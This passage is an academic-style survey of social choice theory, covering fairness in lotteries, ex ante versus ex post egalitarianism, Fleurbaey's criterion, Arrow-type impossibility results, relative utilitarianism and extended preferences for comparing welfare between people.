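Broome accepts that the toss can be better but denies that this violates independence. As Sharadin explains in *Fairness and the Strengths of Agents' Claims*, Broome thinks fairness requires us to satisfy people's claims in proportion to their strength, and when we cannot divide a good, a chance of getting it is a substitute. If Ana gets the good without a toss, Ben is treated unfairly in a way he would not be if he lost a toss. Suppose this unfairness lowers his utility from 0 to −0.2. Total utility is then 0.8 without a toss and 1 with one, so even a utilitarian prefers the toss. The derivation above fails because "Ana gets it" is no longer the same outcome in both policies.

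Redescribing outcomes could make any preferences satisfy the axioms if we may split an outcome in two whenever someone's preferences would otherwise break one. In *Weighing Goods*, Broome therefore lets us distinguish two outcomes only if they differ in a way, such as fairness, that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. A different label isn't enough. So the axioms still rule out some preferences, but we have to decide what matters before we can apply them, and they can't show that Diamond was wrong to care about chances.

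Bradley and Stefánsson see some truth in Broome's reply, but they think it leaves open how to redescribe the outcomes and whether we can do so without contradiction. One difficulty is that Harsanyi's theorem covers all lotteries over the outcomes, including those that yield one outcome for certain. But the outcome "Ana gets the good by winning a fair toss" cannot be certain, because a toss that Ana was certain to win would not be fair.

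Bradley and Stefánsson prefer to count chances among the things people value. A 50% chance of a kidney might be worth more to a patient than half the value of the kidney. If the kidney is worth 1 to each of two patients and a 50% chance of it is worth 0.6, a lottery between them is worth 1.2 in total, while giving the kidney to either outright is worth 1. This approach still adds up the value to each person but drops the assumption that individuals follow ordinary expected utility theory. Eyal, in *Against Fair Chances*, rejects the intuition behind all these repairs, arguing that equal prospects have no intrinsic worth.

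### Equal chances, unequal results

The two coin tosses behind Harsanyi's proof raise a different problem, which *Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance* (Gustafsson, Spears and Zuber, 2023) credits to the economist Roger Myerson.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Together toss | Ana 1, Ben 1 | Ana 0, Ben 0 |
| Apart toss | Ana 1, Ben 0 | Ana 0, Ben 1 |

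Each sibling has the same chances in both rows, so Pareto indifference requires society to be indifferent between the rows. Anyone who prefers the together toss because it always leaves the siblings equal has to reject that principle, whereas Diamond's case does not conflict with it. Gustafsson and colleagues point out that the conflict arises even from a weaker principle, Anteriority, under which society's ranking depends only on which lottery each person faces.

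Equalising chances doesn't help here, because Epstein and Segal's formula uses only expected utilities and so gives both tosses 0.75. *Assessing risky social situations* (Fleurbaey 2009) describes a worse consequence. Suppose climate change will either benefit the extreme latitudes and harm the low ones, or do the reverse, and that either way the distribution of well-being will be much worse than without climate change. If nobody's expected utility falls, a planner who looks only at expected utilities must call the change harmless, although she knows she will regard the result as a catastrophe.

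### Fleurbaey's criterion

Fleurbaey looks for a rule that avoids this and still takes inequality into account. For each final distribution, he finds the level of utility that would be as good as that distribution if everyone had it. This level is called the equally distributed equivalent, and he ranks prospects by its expected value.

One version averages the square roots of people's utilities and squares the result. If Ana has utility 1 and Ben has 0, the average root is ½, which squares to 0.25, so the distribution is as good as one where each has 0.25. The table compares this version with three other rules. "Lower expected utility" is the ex ante rule from the discussion of planners who protect the worse-off, and "sum of square roots" is a simple ex post rule.

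| | Expected sum of utilities | Lower expected utility | Expected sum of square roots | Expected equal equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana gets the good outright | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Apart toss | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Together toss | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 each for certain | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.26 | 0.4 |

Only Fleurbaey's rule ranks the together toss above the apart toss. It also ranks the together toss above 0.4 each for certain, as both siblings do. The sum of square roots ranks 0.4 each for certain above the together toss, although neither option involves inequality.

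Fleurbaey derives his criterion from dominance and two limited Pareto principles. The Pareto principles require society to follow unanimous preferences when there is no risk, and when everyone is equally well off however things turn out. By dominance, a prospect stays as good as before if each possible distribution is replaced with its equal equivalent. Everyone is then equally well off however things turn out, so society must rank the prospect by their shared expected utility.

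The rule can override other unanimous preferences, such as both siblings' preference for the apart toss over 0.4 each for certain. Fleurbaey defends this by comparing what people want with what they would want if they knew more. One sibling will certainly lose the apart toss, and would prefer the 0.4 if they knew they would lose. The planner doesn't know which sibling that will be, but doesn't need to, because an impartial planner would treat either loser the same way.

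Some versions override people less often. One gives the worse-off sibling's utility a weight of ¾ and the better-off sibling's ¼. The scores in the last column stay the same, but society also follows unanimous preferences between unequal prospects, as long as the siblings never change places within either prospect.

This does not satisfy Diamond, because the criterion scores the apart toss no higher than giving Ana the good outright. Fleurbaey assumes, with Broome, that the utilities already include any value in having had a fair chance. Other economists average an ex ante rule with an ex post one. Averaging the second and fourth columns with equal weights gives 0.125 for the outright gift, 0.375 for the apart toss and 0.5 for the together toss, which is the order someone who cares about both chances and results would want. Fleurbaey objects that this combines the drawbacks of both rules.

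### The case for following people's prospects

Harsanyi thought that anyone who found his sum too insensitive to inequality should dispute the Pareto premise rather than the axioms of rational choice, but he warned that this would often mean putting equality ahead of humanitarian concerns. A defender of ex ante Pareto can use the apart toss to support this warning. The planner who imposes 0.4 each overrides the wishes of both people she is supposed to be helping, even though neither is mistaken about the odds.

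Broome and the economist Peter Hammond suggest how egalitarians can keep the principle. If inequality is bad, we can count it in the utilities of the people it affects, and the siblings then no longer face the same lotteries in the two tosses. Fleurbaey finds this attractive but unfinished, because nobody has settled how to adjust the utilities, and some simple adjustments lead back to ordinary ex post egalitarianism.

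Fleurbaey considers a narrower Pareto principle harder to resist. It applies when some people share an equal risk and everyone else faces no risk and is unaffected. Suppose Ben has 2 whatever happens, and Ana can have 2 for certain or toss a coin for 4.01 or 0.01. She expects slightly more from the toss, so the principle favours it. The principle also favours 2 each for certain over a shared toss that gives both siblings 2.99 or both 0.99. By transitivity, Ana's solo toss must be better than the shared one. But on heads, the solo toss gives Ana 4.01 and Ben 2, while the shared toss gives them 2.99 each. On tails, the solo toss gives Ana 0.01 and Ben 2, while the shared toss gives them 0.99 each. The planner who uses square roots prefers the equal distribution both times, so by dominance she cannot rank the solo toss higher. A smaller margin produces the same contradiction for planners with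 a weaker aversion to inequality. Fleurbaey proves that dominance and this narrow principle together again imply a weighted sum of expected utilities.

Fleurbaey's own criterion violates the principle, and the problem is clearest if Ben is dead. In an extreme version of the criterion, a planner maximises the expected utility of whoever is worse off. Suppose Ana is choosing between a utility of 2 for certain and an even chance of 4.2 or 0. If Ben's life had a utility of 10, the planner approves the gamble, which scores 2.1. If his life had a utility of 2, the gamble scores only 1 and she forbids it. It is hard to see why Ana's choice should depend on how well a dead man's life went. Leaving the dead out of the calculation would help, but the planner's verdict could then change merely because someone had died. *Inequality aversion and separability in social risk evaluation* (2013) finds that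 if Fleurbaey's criteria must ignore the utilities of the dead, only the utilitarian form and a special multiplicative form remain. The multiplicative form allows any degree of inequality aversion, but only if individual utilities stay within certain limits.

### Dominance arguments for adding up

Gustafsson and colleagues reach a sum without assuming expected utility for society or for individuals. Their argument starts from dominance for society and Anteriority. Suppose society prefers an even split between Ana and Ben (2 each) to an uneven one (4 and 1) when Cleo is rich, but has the opposite preference when Cleo is poor. A coin decides whether Cleo is rich or poor, and we compare two plans:

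| | Cleo rich | Cleo poor |
|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 | Even split | Uneven split |
| Plan 2 | Uneven split | Even split |

Plan 1 gives society the split it prefers in both cases, so by dominance it is better. But each sibling faces the same lottery under both plans. Ana has an even chance of 2 or 4, Ben of 2 or 1, and Cleo of being rich or poor. By Anteriority the plans are then equally good, which contradicts the dominance verdict. So society's ranking of the splits cannot depend on Cleo's level. This independence leads to an expected sum if we also assume that one person's gains can always make up for other people's losses, that society prefers a prospect if it improves people's lotteries by stochastic dominance, and that continuity holds.

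Stochastic dominance is a weak standard. One lottery dominates another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of utility and a higher chance of reaching at least one. Neither a sure 0.4 nor an even chance of 1 or 0 dominates the other, so society need not share the siblings' preference between them. The theorem therefore allows a sum of transformed utilities, such as the square roots in the table. Society can give priority to the worse-off, but it must still be indifferent between the together and apart tosses.

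An egalitarian can reject Anteriority because it assumes the indifference she disputes. Gustafsson and colleagues have a second theorem that avoids Anteriority by letting the population vary. Suppose Ann will exist only if a coin lands heads, and will then have a utility of 1. Bob will exist either way. The first policy gives him 1 on heads and 7 on tails, and the second gives him 9 on heads and 1 on tails. The second policy offers Bob a better lottery and makes no difference to Ann, so their principle favours it. A planner who maximises expected average utility chooses the first policy, because its expected average is 4 and the second's is 3.

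This principle doesn't by itself settle the choice between the together and apart tosses. Turning one toss into the other requires swapping heads and tails for Ben but not for Ana, and the principle covers only swaps that are the same for everyone sure to exist. But combined with dominance for society and some milder conditions, it again implies an expected sum of transformed utilities, and therefore indifference between the tosses. An ex post egalitarian already relies on dominance, so she would probably have to reject the principle about Bob. She could say that the second policy leaves him far ahead of Ann if the coin lands heads, but she would then be giving him a worse lottery for the sake of equality with someone the choice doesn't affect.

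## Whether lotteries offer a way around Arrow's theorem

Arrow's proof uses only rankings. vNM utilities also record the relative sizes of the gaps between options, so a rule that takes them as input might satisfy all of Arrow's conditions. Samuelson conjectured in 1967 that no such rule could. Sen proved an impossibility result of this kind in 1970, as Theorem 8*2 of his book *Collective Choice and Social Welfare*.

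### Why the extra information disappears

Sen studied rules that take each person's utility function as input instead of her ranking. IIA then means that society's ranking of two options depends only on the numbers people assign to those two. He also required that society's ranking stay the same if we change the zero or the unit of anyone's scale, because both are arbitrary.

Suppose Ana's utilities are 10 for selling the house and 9 for renting it out, and Ben's are 0 and 50. If we subtract 9 from Ana's numbers and divide Ben's by 50, Ana has 1 for selling and 0 for renting, and Ben has the reverse. In a second profile, Ana has 1,000 and 3 and Ben has 6 and 7, which we can rescale to the same ones and zeros. Rescaling never changes the social ranking, and IIA requires society to rank selling and renting the same way whenever the numbers for those two options match. Society must therefore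 rank them the same way in both original profiles, even though Ana's preference looks slight in the first and enormous in the second.

The same method works for any pair of options and any number of people. Anyone who prefers the first option has values of 1 for the first and 0 for the second, anyone who prefers the second has the reverse, and anyone indifferent has 0 for both. The social ranking of the pair then depends only on which option each person prefers, if either, so the rule satisfies Arrow's original version of IIA, and his theorem implies a dictator. Roberts (2006) explains in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach* that comparing the sizes of two gaps between options takes at least three options, and IIA excludes the third.

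Brandl and Brandt (2017), in *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences*, explain that Mongin extended Sen's result to vNM utilities over lotteries. Sen's own proof doesn't cover this case because it assumes that people can assign any utilities to any options, whereas the vNM utility of a coin flip between selling and renting must lie halfway between the utilities of the two. This restriction rules out some profiles, so Sen's proof alone left open whether a rule for lotteries could avoid his result.

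An impossibility theorem by Ehud Kalai and David Schmeidler uses a weaker form of IIA, which lets society's ranking of the lotteries over a set of options depend on how people rank all the lotteries over that set. With three options, people's rankings of lotteries show how close each person considers the middle option to the best. With two, they add no information, because everyone who prefers selling to renting ranks lotteries over the two by the chance of selling. Arrow's theorem therefore still implies that one person is a dictator over the plain options. Kalai and Schmeidler proved that if there are at least four options and society satisfies the vNM axioms, its ranking of lotteries must also be one person's.

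### Harsanyi's theorem across many profiles

Another possibility is to keep IIA in its numerical form and treat the units of utility as meaningful. Harsanyi's original theorem covers a single profile, so it allows a planner to give Ben a weight of 1 if he likes opera and 1,000 if he likes football. In Mongin's version, the rule must apply to every profile of vNM utility functions, and it follows that the weights are the same in all of them.

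The proof has two stages. First, Pareto indifference and IIA together imply that only the utility numbers matter. For the case where any utilities are possible, Blackorby and Bossert (2004) call this result the welfarism theorem in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*. If selling gives Ana 3 and Ben 5, and renting gives Ana 4 and Ben 2, society must rank any other two options with those numbers the same way, in any profile. Society therefore has a single ranking of lists of utilities.

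The vNM axioms then make this ranking linear. Suppose society is indifferent between 3 for Ana with 5 for Ben and 4 for Ana with 2 for Ben. One extra unit for Ana makes up for three fewer for Ben, and by independence the same rate of exchange applies everywhere. If swapping people's names must also leave the ranking unchanged, the rate is one to one.

Coulhon and Mongin (1989), who proved an earlier version, stress that they did not have to assume that units are comparable between people, because comparability follows from the other conditions. Nebel, in *Extensive measurement in social choice*, quotes Mongin's description of this as a "surprise effect" of Harsanyi's theorem. However, the theorem requires numbers that are already on a common scale, so it doesn't derive comparisons from people's attitudes to risk. A planner who insists that units are arbitrary can give weight to only one person,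 who is then a dictator, as in Sen's result.

### Scaling everyone from zero to one

Relative utilitarianism keeps the units of utility arbitrary and gives up IIA. It scales each person's utilities so that her worst option gets 0 and her best gets 1, then adds them across people. Dhillon and Mertens (1999) proved that this is the only rule satisfying a weakened set of Arrow's conditions for preferences over lotteries. Their replacement for IIA requires society to disregard an unavailable option only when there is a lottery over the available options that everyone finds exactly as good. Karni and Weymark (2024) derive the rule from Harsanyi's premises plus an impartiality condition for cases where two people have opposed preferences of equal strength and everyone else is indifferent.

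The table shows how the rule violates IIA. Ana's and Ben's utilities for x and y are the same in both profiles, and only their utilities for z differ.

| Profile | Option | Ana | Ben | Ana, scaled | Ben, scaled | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana dreads z | x | 10 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.0 |
| | y | 0 | 10 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.9 |
| | z | −90 | 5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ben dreads z | x | 10 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
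| | y | 0 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| | z | 5 | −90 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

Society prefers y over x by 1.9 to 1.0 when Ana dreads z, and x over y by the same margin when Ben does, even though neither of them has changed their preference between x and y, and z comes last both times.

One can defend the reversal on the grounds that comparisons with z show how much the choice between x and y matters to each person. In the first profile, Ana is indifferent between y for certain and a 90% chance of x with a 10% chance of z, so the step from y to x is only a tenth as large for her as the step from z to x. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, borrow a starker example from Pearce. Four kindergarten children get 1,001 toys each under x and 1,000 under y. A fifth child has a fatal illness and is cured under y but dies under x. Four of the five prefer x, but almost anyone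 would choose y. If we also consider options in which one of the other four dies, we can see from their utilities that an extra toy is worth very little to them, but IIA requires us to ignore this evidence.

But the result depends on which options we use to set the scale. Peitler and Schlag point out that Arrow tacitly assumed menu independence, meaning that the ranking of two options doesn't depend on what else is available. They show that weakening either IIA or menu independence leads to zero-to-one scaling, provided society satisfies the vNM axioms, strong Pareto and equal treatment of people, and there are enough options. The scale is set by every possible option in the setting if we weaken IIA, but only by the available ones if we weaken menu independence.

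The kindergarten example supports only the wider scale. If x and y are the only options and the scale covers just those two, each of the four healthy children contributes 1 to x and 0 to y, so x wins by four to one and the fifth child dies. The wider scale requires someone to decide which possibilities to count. Adding a disaster that only Ana would suffer reduces her influence over everything else. She also has a reason to hide her fears. In the first profile, x and y would tie if she claimed that z was no worse for her than y.

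A deeper objection is that scaling gives everyone the same range, however much they have at stake. The two travellers described earlier have identical preferences over lotteries but very different amounts at stake, yet relative utilitarianism counts a move from Amsterdam to Cardiff equally for both. This may be fair in a vote, where each person should have the same influence, but it is hard to defend when a planner is trying to do the most good.

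### Restricting what people can prefer

Black escaped Arrow's theorem by restricting people's preferences to those that fit a single left-to-right ordering of the options. Brandl and Brandt restrict only how people rank lotteries, and allow any ranking of the options themselves. They keep IIA, strong Pareto and equal treatment of people, but they don't require preferences over lotteries to be transitive.

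In Brandl and Brandt's account, a person compares two lotteries by imagining an independent draw from each, and prefers the lottery that is more likely to give the better result. Society also compares independent draws, and prefers the lottery whose draw a randomly chosen person is more likely to prefer. When each lottery is certain to give one option, this is majority rule. Brandl and Brandt prove that, with at least four options and a sufficiently varied domain, their conditions can hold together only if every person prefers whichever lottery is more likely to give the better result. With at least five options, this rule for society is the only one that satisfies the conditions.

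The three siblings' majority votes about the house went in a circle. If lotteries are allowed, the rule selects a unique best choice for them, which is to give each option a one-third chance. No option or other lottery beats it.

The mixture can be a blend of the alternatives instead of a gamble over them. Brandl and Brandt imagine 100 delegates choosing among four budgets, with a majority cycle among budgets A, B and C. Their rule selects a blend of one sixth A, one sixth B and two thirds C, which gives 25% to education, 26.7% to transport, 30% to health and 18.3% to the military. Withdrawing the fourth budget would not change this result. The example assumes, somewhat unrealistically, that extra spending on a department never brings diminishing returns.

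The rule's main drawback is that it leaves no room for differences in strength of preference. Everyone who ranks Cardiff above Bangkok and Bangkok above Amsterdam must be indifferent between Bangkok and an even chance of the other two. This excludes the travellers who considered Bangkok as good as a 75% or a 95% chance of Cardiff. In the kindergarten example, the rule ranks x higher because four of the five children prefer it.

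People's preferences over lotteries can also be circular. Suppose someone ranks four options a, b, c, d from best to worst, and consider these lotteries:

- c for certain
- a 40% chance of a and a 60% chance of d
- a 60% chance of b and a 40% chance of d

She prefers c to the gamble on a, because the gamble gives a worse result 60% of the time. She prefers the gamble on a to the gamble on b, because it gives a better result 40% of the time and a worse one only 36% of the time. She prefers the gamble on b to c, because the gamble gives a better result 60% of the time.

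The usual objection to circular preferences is that someone who has them will pay for a series of swaps that leaves her where she started. Brandl and Brandt reply that if all mixtures are available, she can choose her favourite and refuse every swap. This works only while the mixtures remain available. Once the siblings have drawn lots, two of the three will prefer some other option to the one drawn.

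If people instead satisfy the vNM axioms, and society must too, Brandl and Brandt show that their conditions can hold together only if each person sorts the options into two classes, good and bad. With at least four options, the rule must then be approval voting, which ranks options by how many people consider them good. IIA causes no problem here, because a third option can never make the gap between a good option and a bad one look smaller.

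### Welfare with a real zero

Sen's rescaling argument requires adjusting both the zero and the unit of each person's welfare scale. If welfare has a real zero, only the unit is arbitrary, and the ratio of someone's welfare in x to her welfare in y is informative even without a third option. Nebel asks what would follow if we could measure welfare as we measure length. Laying two rods end to end gives a rod whose length is the sum of theirs. Similarly, we might join two stretches of history and suppose that a person's welfare in the whole is the sum of her welfare in the parts.

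Nebel accordingly weakens IIA, so that society's ranking of x and y may also depend on how people rank combinations of them, such as two copies of x against three of y. Non-dictatorial rules then become possible. When everyone's welfare is positive, for example, we can multiply:

| | Ana | Ben | Sum | Product | Sum if Ben's numbers triple | Product if Ben's numbers triple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
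| x | 5 | 1 | 6 | 5 | 8 | 15 |
| y | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 11 | 18 |

Changing Ben's unit reverses the ranking by sums but not the ranking by products.

The product rule fails if welfare can be zero or negative, and Nebel proves that no rule satisfying strong Pareto can then treat everyone alike. Suppose Ana has welfare 2 and Ben has 0, written (2, 0). By equal treatment, (2, 0) is as good as (0, 2), which is better than (0, 1) by strong Pareto. So (2, 0) is better than (0, 1), and by the same reasoning (0, 2) is better than (1, 0). But if we halve Ana's numbers and double Ben's, the first comparison becomes (1, 0) against (0, 2), and the order must stay the same. So (1, 0) is better than (0, 2), which contradicts the second comparison.

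Nebel also considers requiring society's valuations, like individual welfare, to add up when histories are joined. Social welfare must then be a weighted sum of individual welfare, and since each person's units are arbitrary, only one person can have a positive weight. If welfare can be compared between people, the corresponding conditions lead to classical utilitarianism, which maximises total welfare even when the population varies.

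Nebel considers it an open question whether we can measure welfare this way. One reason for doubt is that order doesn't affect a sum, so a miserable decade followed by a happy one would have to be exactly as good as the reverse.

### Whether comparisons are necessary

Arrow and Sen concluded that satisfactory social choice requires comparisons of welfare between people. Such comparisons help. As Roberts explains, if we can compare people's gains and losses but not their levels of welfare, the rules that satisfy the numerical versions of Arrow's conditions are weighted sums. If we can compare only levels, society's welfare in each state must be the level of one person, such as the worst-off.

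Even when both levels and gains can be compared, some reasonable views are ruled out. Suppose a planner is indifferent between 10 each and a split of 8 and 14. Doubling all the numbers and subtracting 10 preserves every comparison of levels and gains, so she must also be indifferent between 10 each and a split of 6 and 18. She therefore cannot become more averse to inequality as the gap widens. Blackorby and Bossert nevertheless consider comparisons the most promising way around Arrow's theorem.

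Relative utilitarianism looks like a counterexample to the claim that escaping Arrow's theorem requires interpersonal comparisons of welfare, because it works with arbitrary units of utility and gives up only the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). Dhillon and Mertens said that their theorem proved the claim false, and most social choice theorists now think that we can either compare welfare or relax IIA. In *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?*, Baccelli (2022) argues that relaxing IIA is itself a way of comparing people, so these are not two separate options.

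Ratios of utility differences are the same on every vNM scale. When Ana dreads z, the utility difference between x and y is a tenth of her range from worst option to best, while for Ben it is the whole range. Relative utilitarianism compares these fractions, which are facts about welfare even if we assume no common unit. Borda's method compares how many options each person ranks below a given one, which Baccelli classes as a comparison of personal data other than welfare. Both comparisons need a third option, so IIA excludes them.

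We also don't always have to relax IIA. The product rule satisfies the numerical form of IIA when welfare is positive and has a real zero. It ranks y above x in the table because Ben is three times as well off in y as in x, while Ana is only two and a half times as well off in x as in y. Baccelli therefore revises the old claim and holds that a rule that respects unanimity and has no dictator must compare either people's welfare or other data about them.

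Marc Fleurbaey and Peter Hammond dismissed a similar claim as not very profound, since even choosing a dictator involves comparing something. Baccelli answers that choosing a dictator requires comparing only names, which has little to do with measuring anything about people's lives. This answer is convincing, but the revised claim is much weaker than the original. Arrow and Sen were concerned with who is better off and who gains more, and fractions of a range don't settle either question. The fractions are identical for the two travellers, although one has far more at stake. To account for that difference, a planner needs information that vNM utilities don't contain, and extended preferences are one proposed source of it.

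## Preferences about being another person

If a person's well-being depends only on her preferences, it is hard to explain how one of the two travellers could have more at stake than the other. In *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, Greaves and Lederman (2016) examine this problem for preference-satisfaction theories, which hold that a person's life goes better the more she gets what she prefers. Careful versions count only preferences about her own life, and only those she would have if she were rational and knew the facts. For example, if Ahmed prefers to leave home at 6 only because he wrongly believes he must do so to catch the 7 o'clock train, leaving at 6.30 may still be better for him.

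A preference-based theory of well-being starts from a separate ranking of possible worlds for each person. Emily's ranking determines which worlds are better for Emily, and Faruk's which are better for Faruk, but the two rankings don't determine how a place in hers compares with a place in his. By contrast, someone who thinks well-being is pleasure can compare people's brain states, and someone who thinks it consists of goods such as knowledge and friendship can compare their circumstances.

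Some comparisons of well-being between people are too obvious to give up. For example, Greaves and Lederman are better off than the average slave in ancient Rome was, and a five-dollar mosquito net benefits a child in a malarial region more than keeping the five dollars would benefit the donor.

Extended preferences would link people's separate rankings. Suppose Makena prefers meat to fish and Laurence prefers fish to meat. Makena might also prefer eating meat as herself to eating fish as Laurence, with Laurence's tastes. Her ranking then includes both people's positions, so it contains level comparisons. If her preferences over lotteries between such positions satisfy the vNM axioms, her utilities also provide unit comparisons.

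### The impartial observer

Harsanyi used this idea in *Cardinal Utility in Welfare Economics and in the Theory of Risk-taking* (1953), two years before he published his theorem about weighted sums. He wanted to separate moral judgements from selfish ones. Mongin explains in *The Impartial Observer Theorem of Social Ethics* (2001) that Harsanyi imagined an observer who chooses between societies in "complete ignorance" of his own position, with an equal chance of occupying each position. The economist William Vickrey sketched a similar argument in a single paragraph in 1945. Vickrey's observer doesn't know what his income will be, but he keeps his own tastes. From 1955 onwards, Harsanyi required the observer to take on the tastes of whoever he turns out to be.

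Suppose an observer is comparing two plans for the siblings' house, and these are his vNM utilities for being each sibling, with that sibling's tastes:

| | Being Ana | Being Ben | Being Cleo | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sell | 8 | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| Rent | 7 | 6 | 5 | 6 |

An equal chance of being each sibling is a lottery, so the observer values each plan at its average utility across the three siblings. He therefore prefers renting, even though Ana and Cleo would both rather sell. All six numbers come from one person's utility function, so they share a zero and a unit. The equal chances also give the siblings equal weights. Harsanyi's 1955 theorem provides neither a common unit nor equal weights, but the observer's preferences seem to provide both.

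Mongin doubts that impartiality requires this much. We can be impartial by treating people alike, without pretending not to know who we are. Complete ignorance also does not oblige anyone to treat all positions as equally likely. The philosopher John Rawls thought the observer should not use probabilities at all. Mongin considers letting each observer use his own probabilities, but different observers may then give the siblings different weights.

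Observers can disagree even if they all accept equal chances. Suppose a second observer thinks being Ben after a sale is less bad and gives it 5 instead of 1. This raises the average for selling to 6⅓, so she prefers to sell. Both observers still respect each sibling's own ranking of the two plans. Harsanyi therefore needs every observer to have the same extended preferences, and Mongin argues that he never successfully defends this assumption.

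### Whether such preferences make sense

If Makena would like to be Laurence, it is hard to describe the state of affairs she favours. It can't be one in which she is identical to Laurence, because she knows they are two different people.

Adler (2014), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons*, develops this objection with the case of Sue Dean, who was born in 1980 and has to compare Cleopatra's life with Shakespeare's. Sue could have been richer or more powerful, but she could not have been born centuries earlier, so she could not have been Mark Antony's lover or written *Hamlet*. On Harsanyi's view, which Adler calls empathy-based, she must compare having all of Cleopatra's attributes with having all of Shakespeare's, and neither is possible for her.

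Adler considers several ways to rescue the comparison and rejects them all:

- Sue could ignore the attributes she couldn't have had. But if a person's psychological history is one of them, she would have to ignore much of what makes a life good or bad.
- She could compare only what the two lives feel like from the inside. But someone with exactly Shakespeare's experiences, whose plays were in fact junk, would have a worse life than Shakespeare.
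- She could think "I am Cleopatra", as an actor might. But people often prefer a dramatic life in fiction to one they would actually want.
- She could consider the question while suffering from amnesia, so that she might really be Cleopatra for all she knows. But she would then lack information about herself that a well-informed preference requires, such as whether her parents indoctrinated her.

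Adler also worries that observers may have preferences of the wrong kind. Suppose five people have incomes ranging from $20,000 to $100,000. An impartial observer might not mind whether she was the poorest or the richest of them, since the distribution is the same either way. Her indifference is no evidence that the two are equally well off. Greaves and Lederman avoid this problem by counting only self-interested preferences, but Adler thinks nobody has managed to separate these from other preferences without relying on the idea of well-being.

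Adler's own account replaces empathy with sympathy, which means caring about someone instead of imagining oneself in her place. After her defeat at Actium, Cleopatra could die from a snakebite or spend the rest of her life in a Roman prison. Sue can ask which outcome she herself would prefer if she cared only about Cleopatra. Her answer is an ordinary preference between possible worlds. But Sue cannot care only about Cleopatra and only about Shakespeare at the same time, so to compare the two she has to judge who is better off.

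Greaves and Lederman object that such a judgement is a belief, while the purpose of extended preferences was to derive comparisons from preferences. Adler admits that his account uses the concept of well-being, but denies that this makes it viciously circular. He compares it to defining red objects as those that look red to normal observers. Greaves and Lederman doubt that well-being works this way. Perhaps being cool only requires that other people think you are cool, but being good takes more than that. Adler's account could still be a useful way of making comparisons, but anyone who thinks that preferences alone determine how well a life goes cannot use it.

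Greaves and Lederman instead argue that extended preferences are ordinary preferences, of a kind philosophers already understand. The philosopher John Perry once noticed that someone was spilling sugar in a supermarket, but didn't realise that it was him. David Lewis described a madman called Heimson who believes that he is David Hume, though he may know that *Heimson* is not Hume. One way to represent his delusion is with centred worlds, each of which pairs a possible world with a person at its centre. The truth of Heimson's belief that Hume was born in Edinburgh depends only on the world, while the truth of his belief that he himself was born there also depends on who is at the centre.

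An extended alternative is a centred world. When Makena considers being Laurence and eating fish, she considers a world where Laurence eats fish, with Laurence at its centre. That world is possible, and nobody in it is both Makena and Laurence. Her ordinary preference for meat over fish is the special case in which she is at the centre of both the worlds she compares.

Makena doesn't need amnesia either, because people can prefer that something were true while knowing it is false. Someone with an incurable illness, for example, can prefer to be well. The example also weakens Adler's point about fiction, since wishing to be well is unlike enjoying a story. The comparison isn't perfect, because a sick person could have been healthy, whereas Makena could never have been Laurence. But most people easily understand the claim that John would prefer being Queen Victoria to being Spartacus, and centred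 worlds give a consistent account of what it means.

### Whether everyone shares them

Harsanyi and Arrow thought that everyone has the same extended preferences, once we describe the alternatives fully enough. Greaves and Lederman call this the principle of full coincidence. If it were true, we could say that one person is better off than another whenever the shared ranking places her position higher.

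Harsanyi argued from psychological laws that everyone has the same extended preferences. Suppose Olga prefers an academic's life and Neil prefers a banker's. Something in their genes or upbringing must have caused the difference. Harsanyi proposed to include these causes in the alternatives, so that Olga and Neil would compare having an academic's life, tastes and formative influences with having a banker's. He thought nothing would then be left to make them disagree.

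Broome (1993), in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, shows where this goes wrong. Suppose your preferences between comfort (c) and excitement (e) depend on your age (t), according to the formula

U = (t/100) log c + (1 − t/100) log e.

Comfort has a weight of 0.2 when you are 20 and 0.8 when you are 80. If you have 60 units of comfort and 40 of excitement, U rises from 3.77 at age 20 to 4.01 at age 80, using natural logarithms. It might seem to follow that you would prefer to be old. But we can multiply the formula by 100/t to get

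V = log c + (100/t − 1) log e.

At any given age, V ranks every combination of comfort and excitement exactly as U does. But with the same amounts of both, V *falls* from 18.85 at age 20 to 5.02 at age 80. Both formulas show how your preferences between comfort and excitement depend on your age, but neither shows whether you would rather be young or old.

The same is true of extended preferences. Psychological laws might provide a single formula that predicts anyone's extended preferences from the causes that shaped them, but the formula would produce different rankings for different causes. Olga's upbringing led her to value knowledge, so she prefers an academic's life with an academic's upbringing and tastes. Neil's led him to value money, so he prefers a banker's life with a banker's upbringing and tastes. Olga can see that she would value money if she had grown up as Neil did, but she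 grew up differently and still prefers the academic's life. Broome, who used himself and a financial adviser as the example, calls it "a fantasy" that thinking about the causes of our preferences frees us from their influence.

Broome finds a second argument mixed in with Harsanyi's. If Olga took on all of Neil's characteristics, nothing of her own personality would remain. That life would therefore be just as good for her as it is for Neil, or for anyone else who took on his characteristics. So if people prefer whatever is better for them, they should all rank such lives the same way.

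Broome accepts all of this reasoning except the last step. Neil's life can't be better than some third person's merely because Olga prefers it. Her preference could at most indicate which life is better, and only if she were rational and well informed. Rational and well-informed people would have to agree only if there were always a fact about which of two lives is better, and Broome doubts there is one for the academic and the financial adviser. Someone who thinks pleasure is the only good could reply that there is always such a fact, but then the amount of pleasure, not anyone's extended preferences, would determine who is better off.

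Broome (1998), in *Extended preferences*, concludes more broadly that we must have a source of information about well-being other than preferences. He argues that preferences cannot provide comparisons between people, yet such comparisons are clearly possible.

### The principle of acceptance

People who disagree about whether it is better to be Olga or Neil might still agree about what is better for Olga. Harsanyi's principle of acceptance requires this agreement. If Olga finds one world at least as good for herself as another, everyone else must rank being Olga in the first world at least as high as being Olga in the second. The principle appeals to people who dislike paternalism. Voorhoeve, in *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*, similarly wants a public standard of welfare that each person can recognise, as far as is reasonable, as reflecting what matters to her.

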